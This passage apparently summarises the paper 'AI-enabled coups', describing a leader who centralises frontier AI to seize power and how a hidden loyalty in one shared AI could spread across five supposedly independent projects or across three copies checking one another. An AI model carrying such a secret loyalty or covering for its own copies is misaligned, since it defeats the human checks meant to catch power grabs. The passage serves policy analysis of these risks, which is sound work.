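A head of state could also use a single project to seize power. *AI-enabled coups* describes a president who puts all frontier AI development under a new agency in the name of national security, then uses its systems to win elections, watch the public and finally dissolve the legislature. Davidson and his co-authors advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

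Five companies are not independent, however, if they all use one company's AI to build their systems, which *AI-enabled coups* notes would still leave a single point of failure. In the example, a loyalty in the shared AI could spread to all five projects. With inspectors who catch 60 percent of attempts, the chance of this would be 4 percent, four times the risk of capture at the single project. The same problem arises when a ministry asks three copies of one model to check one another's work, because a loyalty in one copy is in all three. Before a government relies on several suppliers, it therefore has to find out which AI systems those suppliers used.
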